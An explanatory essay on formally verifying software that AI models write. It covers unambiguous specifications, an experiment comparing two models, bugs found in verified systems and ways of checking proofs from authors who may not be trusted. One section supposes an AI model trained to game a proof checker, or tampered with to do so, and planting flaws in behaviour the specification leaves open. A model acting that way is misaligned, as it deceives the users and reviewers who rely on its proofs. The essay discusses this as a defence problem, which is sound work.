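To prove that the parser is unambiguous, one must prove that no two integers have the same printed form. If 7 and 8 both printed as "7", the parser could correctly return either number for that text. The round trip then follows, because the parser must return x for the printed form of x. The second law also follows, because the parser accepts only text that the printer can produce.

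The specification gives a result for every string, including the hostile inputs that the round-trip property leaves open. A parser that crashed on "abc", returned 12 for it or ran it as a program would violate the specification.

In the earlier example with four messages and eight codewords, the round-trip property allows 1,680 encoders, with 625 decoders for each. If the specification defines the decoder as the encoder's inverse, with an error for every other codeword, each encoder has only one possible decoder. Djinnlang's rule applies to the encoder too, so the author must also say which codeword each message gets, and only one encoder-decoder pair remains. If a programmer then swaps the codewords for B and C in both programs, the proof fails unless the specification contains the same swap.

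The resulting parser returns an error for "007", "+7", "-0" and " 7", because the printer never writes them. This strictness is often an advantage for data that programs exchange, since any two parsers that meet the specification agree on every string, but it is a nuisance for text that people type.

Whoever writes the specification chooses how strict to be, and an unambiguous choice isn't necessarily a good one. An earlier version of the parser in *Djinnlang* returns 0 for invalid text, which is also unambiguous, but a program that calls it can't distinguish "abc" from "0".

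To let the parser accept spaces before a number, the designers replace the printer in the parser's definition with a relation that links each natural number to many strings, with any number of spaces, tabs or line breaks in front. The parser must return 12 for both "12" and " 12", so its output is still unambiguous. If the printer's specification uses the same relation, it needs one more line to choose among the strings. That line requires the text of a natural number to start with a digit.

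### Three programs and a compiler

Djinnlang's designers tested the approach on three programs:

- **A Sudoku solver.** It returns a solution or reports that there is none. Because some puzzles have several solutions, the specification asks for the one that forms the smallest number when all 81 digits are read in order.
- **A compressor.** It uses LZ77, the method of copying earlier text that Deflate also uses. The specification requires the fewest possible pieces, so a compressor that returns its input unchanged doesn't qualify.
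- **An interpreter for a small programming language.** It must stop after exactly the right number of steps when it reaches a limit.

The three specifications produced 256 proof obligations, which are gaps that an AI model must fill with code or a proof. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each filled all 256 without changing any specification. The two models' Sudoku solvers therefore return the same grid for every puzzle.

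Each model then had one round to make its programs faster. The table shows the results after that round.

| Program | Lines of specification | Lines of code (Fable / Astra) | Timed task | Fable | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 448 / 197 | Hard puzzles | 0.13 s | 47.8 s |
| Compressor | 81 | 545 / 210 | 4 MB of text | 0.63 s | 25.6 s |
| Interpreter | 166 | 1,440 / 359 | A billion steps | 18.5 s | 189.3 s |

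On the hard puzzles, Astra's solver took about 370 times as long as Fable's, though both had valid proofs of the same specification. The first version of Astra's solver had not finished after 15 minutes. Astra's first compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed within about a tenth of a second on all three files for which the designers report times. Its proof was still valid, because Dafny's model of a program has no limit on stack memory. A specification that permits only one output therefore leaves speed, memory use and timing leaks open.

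Fable's programs were faster than Astra's, but they took 21 hours and an estimated $1,026 to produce, including $666 spent on making them faster. Astra's took 33 minutes and an estimated $47. The designers caution that the two cost estimates aren't directly comparable, and that Astra might have written faster programs if it had worked longer.

The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator. Its specification has 4,088 lines and produced 2,106 obligations. GPT 6 Astra met them with 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. To get started, the designers had an AI model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. The finished translator then reproduced its own obligations byte for byte and verified its own proofs.

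While the designers were drafting this specification, failed proofs led them to four errors in it, each of which made an obligation impossible to prove. But if the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer sees only a timeout, which could mean that the specification is contradictory, that the proof is hard or that the model is too weak. The designers did not run into this problem in any of their four programs.

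### A slow program as the specification

Another way to allow only one output is to use a simple program as the specification of a fast one. De Moura recommends this in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. A person and an AI together write a version that is inefficient but obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that

∀ x. fast(x) = slow(x)

A specification can be a slow, simple program. If the program is deterministic and always finishes, it gives exactly one output for each input, so there is no need to prove separately that an output exists and is unique. To specify the largest number in a list, the program could sort the list and return the last element. lean-zip defines the meaning of a Deflate string this way, using a simple decoder that works on a list of bits.

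Most programmers will find a simple program easier to write than a set of logical formulas, and they can run it on examples to look for mistakes. But a program used as a specification fixes the output in every case, including those its author never thought about. If a slow search starts from the left, it returns the lowest matching position, and the fast version must do the same even if no caller cares which position it gets. The program's mistakes also become requirements. If somebody had used Coglio's first Ethereum decoder as the reference, every faster decoder would have had to accept [129, 5] as an encoding of the byte 5.

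The method suits decompressors much better than compressors. If the reference were a slow compressor, every fast one would have to produce the same bytes, so nobody could improve the compression without first changing the specification.

Senjak and Hofmann considered using a decompression function as their specification of Deflate. They decided against it because decompression can use several algorithms, which they would have had to prove equivalent. They thought a relation between messages and bit strings would be clearer, and probably easier to translate into other proof languages.

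### A relation that allows several encodings

In Senjak and Hofmann's specification, R(a, s) means that the bit string s is a valid encoding of the message a. They deliberately allow many strings to encode the same message. To make the relation suitable for decoding, they prove two properties, which they call strong uniqueness and strong decidability.

Strong uniqueness means that no string can begin with two different valid encodings. Writing ++ for joining strings, it is

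s ++ t = s′ ++ t′ ∧ R(a, s) ∧ R(b, s′) ⇒ a = b ∧ s = s′

The decoder can therefore tell both what the message is and where its encoding ends, which matters when other data follow. Carlsson and Rönning give an example of an ambiguous code that encodes a as 10 and b as 100. A decoder that receives 100 cannot tell whether it is b, or a followed by other data starting with 0.

Strong decidability means that for every string, one can either find a valid encoding at its start or show that there is none. In Coq (now called Rocq), the proof language Senjak and Hofmann used, proving this constructively requires giving a method for finding the encoding. Coq can then turn the proof into a working decoder. Both properties still hold when one relation follows another in a stream, so they could prove them for small parts of Deflate and combine the results.

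Together, the two properties ensure that the decoder has only one correct result for each string, either a message or an error, just as unambiguity and existence ensure a single output in Djinnlang. They still allow different encoders. When the small example used the third bit of each codeword as padding, one decoder and 16 encoders were correct.

Senjak and Hofmann also proved a uniqueness theorem about Deflate's code tables, which shows how such a proof can expose a gap in a written standard. A compressed file lists only the lengths of the codewords, so the compressor and the decompressor must derive the same codewords from them. The standard's two rules are that codewords of equal length are consecutive, in the order of their symbols, and that shorter codewords come before longer ones.

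For four symbols with codewords of lengths 1, 3, 3 and 3, these rules allow

0, 100, 101, 110

but they also allow

0, 101, 110, 111

The algorithm printed in the standard gives the first set. Senjak and Hofmann's formal version adds a rule that excludes the second set because that set skips 100. This rule let them prove that the lengths determine the codewords, which would otherwise be false.

Their relation doesn't limit running time either. In their 2016 tests, the verified decompressor took 44 minutes to unpack a spreadsheet of about 1 MB, while an unverified version that copied earlier text differently took seconds. The relation also permits a compressor that stores everything uncompressed, which Djinnlang's LZ77 specification excludes.

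### What a complete specification costs

A complete specification can be almost as long as the program. The one for Djinnlang's translator is 87% as long as the code that implements it. Its designers often repeated themselves on purpose to expose contradictions, and did not try to keep it short. Error messages and instructions about the order of events also took up much of it.

Among the smaller programs, the length of the code relative to its specification varied widely. Astra's first compressor was shorter than its specification, at 72 lines against 81, but it crashed. Fable's optimised interpreter was almost nine times as long as its specification. People save the most reading when a fast program is complicated but what it computes is simple to describe.

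A long specification also gives its author more chances to make mistakes, and only some of them cause a proof to fail. Contradictions and gaps do, because they violate existence or unambiguity, but a consistent mistake violates neither. For example, changing ≤ to ≥ in the specification of the largest number makes it specify the smallest, and both conditions still hold. Silva and colleagues found a real specification that allowed one output per input, but not the output that the English description asked for.

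The round-trip property is still useful as a check on a longer specification. Djinnlang lets an author state extra properties, which the AI must prove from the specification. An author who specifies a printer and a parser separately could add the round trip as one of these properties, and the proof would fail if the two descriptions didn't match. This check would not reveal a misreading of the standard that appears in both.

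Sometimes the author also wants to leave a choice open. Djinnlang's designers give as examples the wording of error messages and the choice between library functions that do the same job. They would like future versions to allow such choices as exceptions. At present, an author who would accept any valid Sudoku solution must specify a particular one.

Some programs need more than one permitted output. A program that generates encryption keys, for example, must not return the same key every time. Its specification can treat random bits as an extra input, but then something outside the specification has to supply them. Programs that do several things at once are even harder to specify this way, because their results can depend on which part runs first. Djinnlang can't express such programs, and its designers call reconciling them with unambiguity an open problem.

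## How much trust a checked proof supports

A checked proof connects a specification to a mathematical description of a program. The program on somebody's computer is a physical thing, and the proof applies to it only if everything in the trusted base works. For lean-zip's round-trip theorem, that means five things:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The compiler translates the Lean code faithfully, and the runtime manages memory correctly.
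- The processor and memory chips work as designed.
- The surrounding code, such as the operating system and the program that calls lean-zip, behaves as the proof assumes.
- The specification describes what the user wants.

If any of these fails, the program can misbehave while the proof remains valid, as the overflow in Lean's runtime showed.

Developers can shift trust from one component to another. SampCert, a Lean library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, runs in an Amazon Web Services product. According to slides from Lean, a custom tool translates the deployed version in place of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust that tool. Developers can also prove a compiler correct, as they did for the C compiler CompCert. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts that work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

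A small component can be more likely to fail than a large one. An operating system has millions of lines of code, but millions of people use it and report its faults. The few hundred lines that connect one verified program to that operating system may have had no users outside the project.

### Bugs in verified software

John Regehr and colleagues ran the 2011 study that found bugs only in CompCert's unverified front end. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. They reported more than 325 compiler bugs and used about six years of processor time on CompCert alone. When the fuzzing of lean-zip became public, Regehr (2026) called his own experience "very similar".

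Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each of these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if one crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Component | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A request that arrives in two pieces crashes the server |
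| Verification tools | 3 | The tools can report that an incorrect program is correct |
| Specifications | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because protocols are the hardest part of such systems to get right, and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. All three tool bugs were in IronFleet, which uses Dafny, but they were in the software around the solver, not in the solver's logic.

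One of Verdi's bugs concerned encoding. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command. The server read this as two requests and sent two replies, so each later request got the reply to the one before it. A proof of the round-trip property for requests, which says that decoding an encoded request returns the original, would have ruled out this bug.

Fonseca and colleagues studied a small sample of three research prototypes and 16 bugs. They left out bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware, so their study can't show how often those components fail. They used their results to decide where to test, and the tool they built for those places detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

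In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company he calls CE Labs. Nine were in code without proofs, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant, a missing step in a calculation and a false proof about converting data to bytes.

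Cryspen's account differs. Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (February 2026) that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), and he has since expanded the study. The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "verified code". A wrong constant in a specification may not put a bug in the program that people run, but it means the proof supports less than users think. Kobeissi is in an open dispute with Cryspen, and his study is a preprint. However, he found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption library, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Cryspen.

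The two sides agree that most bugs are in the unverified parts. Bhargavan reports that HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use, has 135,000 lines of generated code and another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users found bugs more often in the unverified C, which is just over 1% of the total.

Verification can also find few bugs because the code was already well tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the code its contributors examined, though they did find missing safety annotations, misleading documentation and some incorrect results from a bit-shifting operation.

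### Whether an AI can game a proof

People wrote nearly all the proofs in these studies, and they weren't trying to deceive anyone. But an AI model might have been trained to pass the checker, or an attacker might have tampered with the model.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that proof is the right defence against an AI that could game a test suite, because "a proof cannot be gamed". He adds that the company selling the AI should not also supply the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

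An adversary can study a specification as easily as a test suite and put a flaw in behavior the specification leaves open. For example, if the specification requires only that encoding data and then decoding it returns the original, the flaw could be in how the program handles malformed files.

A proof can also be about the wrong program. To verify existing software, people often translate it into a language suited to proofs, and the translation may behave differently. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives the example of a C function that adds 1 to an integer n. Three leading AI models translated it into Python as n + 1. Python's integers can grow without limit, but C's can't, and C doesn't define what happens when this addition overflows. So a valid proof that the Python function always returns a number greater than n wouldn't hold for the C function.

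Trust in a checked proof also depends on the checker. Proof assistants were developed for mathematicians and researchers who wanted valid proofs, so their designers worried more about mistakes than about sabotage. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or compromise the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

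### Checking proofs from an untrusted author

The manual describes four checks, each stronger than the last:

1. The editor shows a double tick when the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. This is enough for everyday work.
2. A command lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind the theorem. It reveals a gap in any earlier result that the proof uses. Lean has three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation.
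3. A tool called lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some attempts to bypass it.
4. A tool called comparator takes a theorem statement from a file that the user wrote and a proof from the untrusted author. It builds the proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, then checks it outside and confirms that it proves the user's statement.

The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean project can run code that its author wrote. The separate statement is also necessary because the author of a proof could otherwise change what the symbols in the theorem mean. After all four checks, the user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the statement.

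Independent checkers reduce the need to trust Lean's official kernel. Reservoir, Lean's package index, documents an option that makes comparator check each proof with both the official kernel and nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, so a false proof passes only if both accept it.

This precaution soon proved relevant. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (July 2026) announces a fix for a fault in the official kernel that would have let a malicious author get a false theorem accepted, even when comparator was used. Nanoda did not have this fault but had a different one, since corrected, and a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

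Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November, including some variants of the same program. They are written in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Eleven entries, including two versions of the official kernel, judged every proof correctly. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

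A faulty checker can still add protection if a proof must also pass others, provided that they don't all have the same faults. But Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean, which its developers derived from the official kernel, probably shares some of the kernel's bugs. Extra checks can be quick, since the Arena's fastest checker takes about a minute of processor time to check Lean's whole mathematics library, against 34 minutes for the official kernel.

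Many people already find this level of risk acceptable. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observes that those who trust their checking software have been "happily letting LLMs write proofs". His example uses HOL Light, a proof checker that has been audited unusually thoroughly. For most users, a fault in the checker is now a smaller worry than a fault in the statement being proved, because attacking the checker takes rare skill, while leaving out a clause is an easy mistake.

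### Which systems anyone can specify

Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, mainly by making proofs cheaper. For most software, proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of bugs. If proofs become cheap, Kleppmann imagines that people will stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He thinks the last obstacle will be cultural.

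Trail of Bits, a security company, rejects the comparison between AI models and compilers because a compiler must preserve the meaning of source code, whereas a model has to guess what an English request means. It advises treating a model's code like that of a junior developer who has never seen the project. Kleppmann's proposal partly answers this objection, because the model would start from a formal specification and have to prove that its code met it. Whoever turned the request into a specification would then have to guess what the request meant.

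For many systems, it may be impossible to write a complete specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that has verified software for decades, distinguishes expensive projects from ones that nobody knows how to do. A verified version of GCC, the widely used C compiler, would be very expensive, but experts know what it would have to do. A web browser belongs to the second group, because nobody can define precisely what it should do.

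A large system may have a two-slide presentation, 7,000 pages of requirements, user manuals and thousands of tests, all of them incomplete and inconsistent with one another. When Galois reports a conflict between the program and one of these, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that the plan changed six months ago.

PDF is a surprising example, since it has a published standard and many working readers. But users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own way. In a large collection, most files are neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, and the result matched neither what existing readers do nor what everyone agrees they should do.

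Galois lists compilers, parsers, encryption libraries and operating-system kernels as the exceptions. Each has a clear boundary, simple mathematics and users who agree about what it should do. In a later article, *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues for using AI to verify such critical components. It points out that Mozilla had just fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, and that attackers have the same bug-finding tools.

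Kleppmann and Galois therefore disagree less than they seem to. Verification could become normal for compression and encryption while word processors never get a complete specification. Partial specifications make verification possible for more software, because one can prove that a browser has no memory errors without specifying everything a browser should do. Galois itself gives memory safety in Rust as an example of a useful specification that leaves most of a program's behaviour open.

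### AI-written proofs in production

There are few clear public examples of organisations that rely on AI-written proofs for software in daily use. Amazon uses SampCert, and Microsoft is verifying its encryption library SymCrypt in Lean, but the slides from Lean don't attribute either set of proofs to AI. A joint project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code plans to use AI.

The nearest example is probably Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company reports that verifying the parts of the software it considered riskiest exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that AI models often overlooked bugs in an ordinary review but found them when they had to construct a proof. So AI-assisted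 proofs can help even a company that keeps all its other checks, because a failed attempt at a proof points to a bug.

### What a user can delegate

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that a human decide what should be proved about the software and leave checking the proof to the verifier. How much work the human has to do depends on the software.

For a sorting routine, the user can delegate almost everything. The specification is one line, but the user should also read the definitions behind it, or take them from a trusted library, because a model could define "in order" so that every list satisfies it. The user also has to decide whether equal items must keep their original order and, if strangers supply the lists, whether to limit the number of comparisons. After that, nobody needs to read the program or the proof.

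When a decompressor has to handle files from strangers, a model can write the program and the proofs, and draft the description of the format. The user must first check that the theorem covers every string and limits the size of the output. The user must then check which code the proof covers, since an application might also use unverified code, such as lean-zip's C bindings or its archive reader.

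Somebody also has to compare the description of the format with the published standard and with files produced by other compressors. Fuzzing the whole application is still worthwhile, and so is running it with a memory limit and without access to private data.

This review has to be repeated whenever the specification changes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when a proof fails, a team under pressure to release can weaken the specification until the proof passes. In a decompressor, the team could do this just by adding a precondition that excludes the difficult files. The article recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code. It also warns that if the specification treats the wrong part of a system as trusted, the proof will only show that the code matches the mistaken specification.

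A user without expert help can delegate much less when the software is an encryption library. A model can write fast arithmetic and prove that it matches a slow, readable version of the published standard. An expert still has to check the readable version, including every constant, and run it on official test cases. Those tests would probably have exposed a wrong constant like the one Kobeissi reported. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a full cryptographic protocol can require an audit of a thousand lines of Lean, even when nobody reads the proofs. The company had Claude display each formal statement beside its English version, which made the audit much easier.

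The expert then has to review the code around the arithmetic. The nine bugs Kobeissi describes in unverified code include a missing check that the standard requires and a counter overflow that made the library reuse a number meant to be unique. In many encryption methods, such reuse can reveal messages.

Avoiding timing leaks needs a separate guarantee. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn constant-time code into code that branches on a secret. He also says Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled version of libcrux is free of such leaks. Trail of Bits has built extensions to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, to prevent them. Conoly and colleagues' verified compiler also prevents them, if its description of what the processor leaks is correct. A user who can't judge that description should choose a library that specialists have already reviewed, whether a person or an AI wrote its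 proofs.
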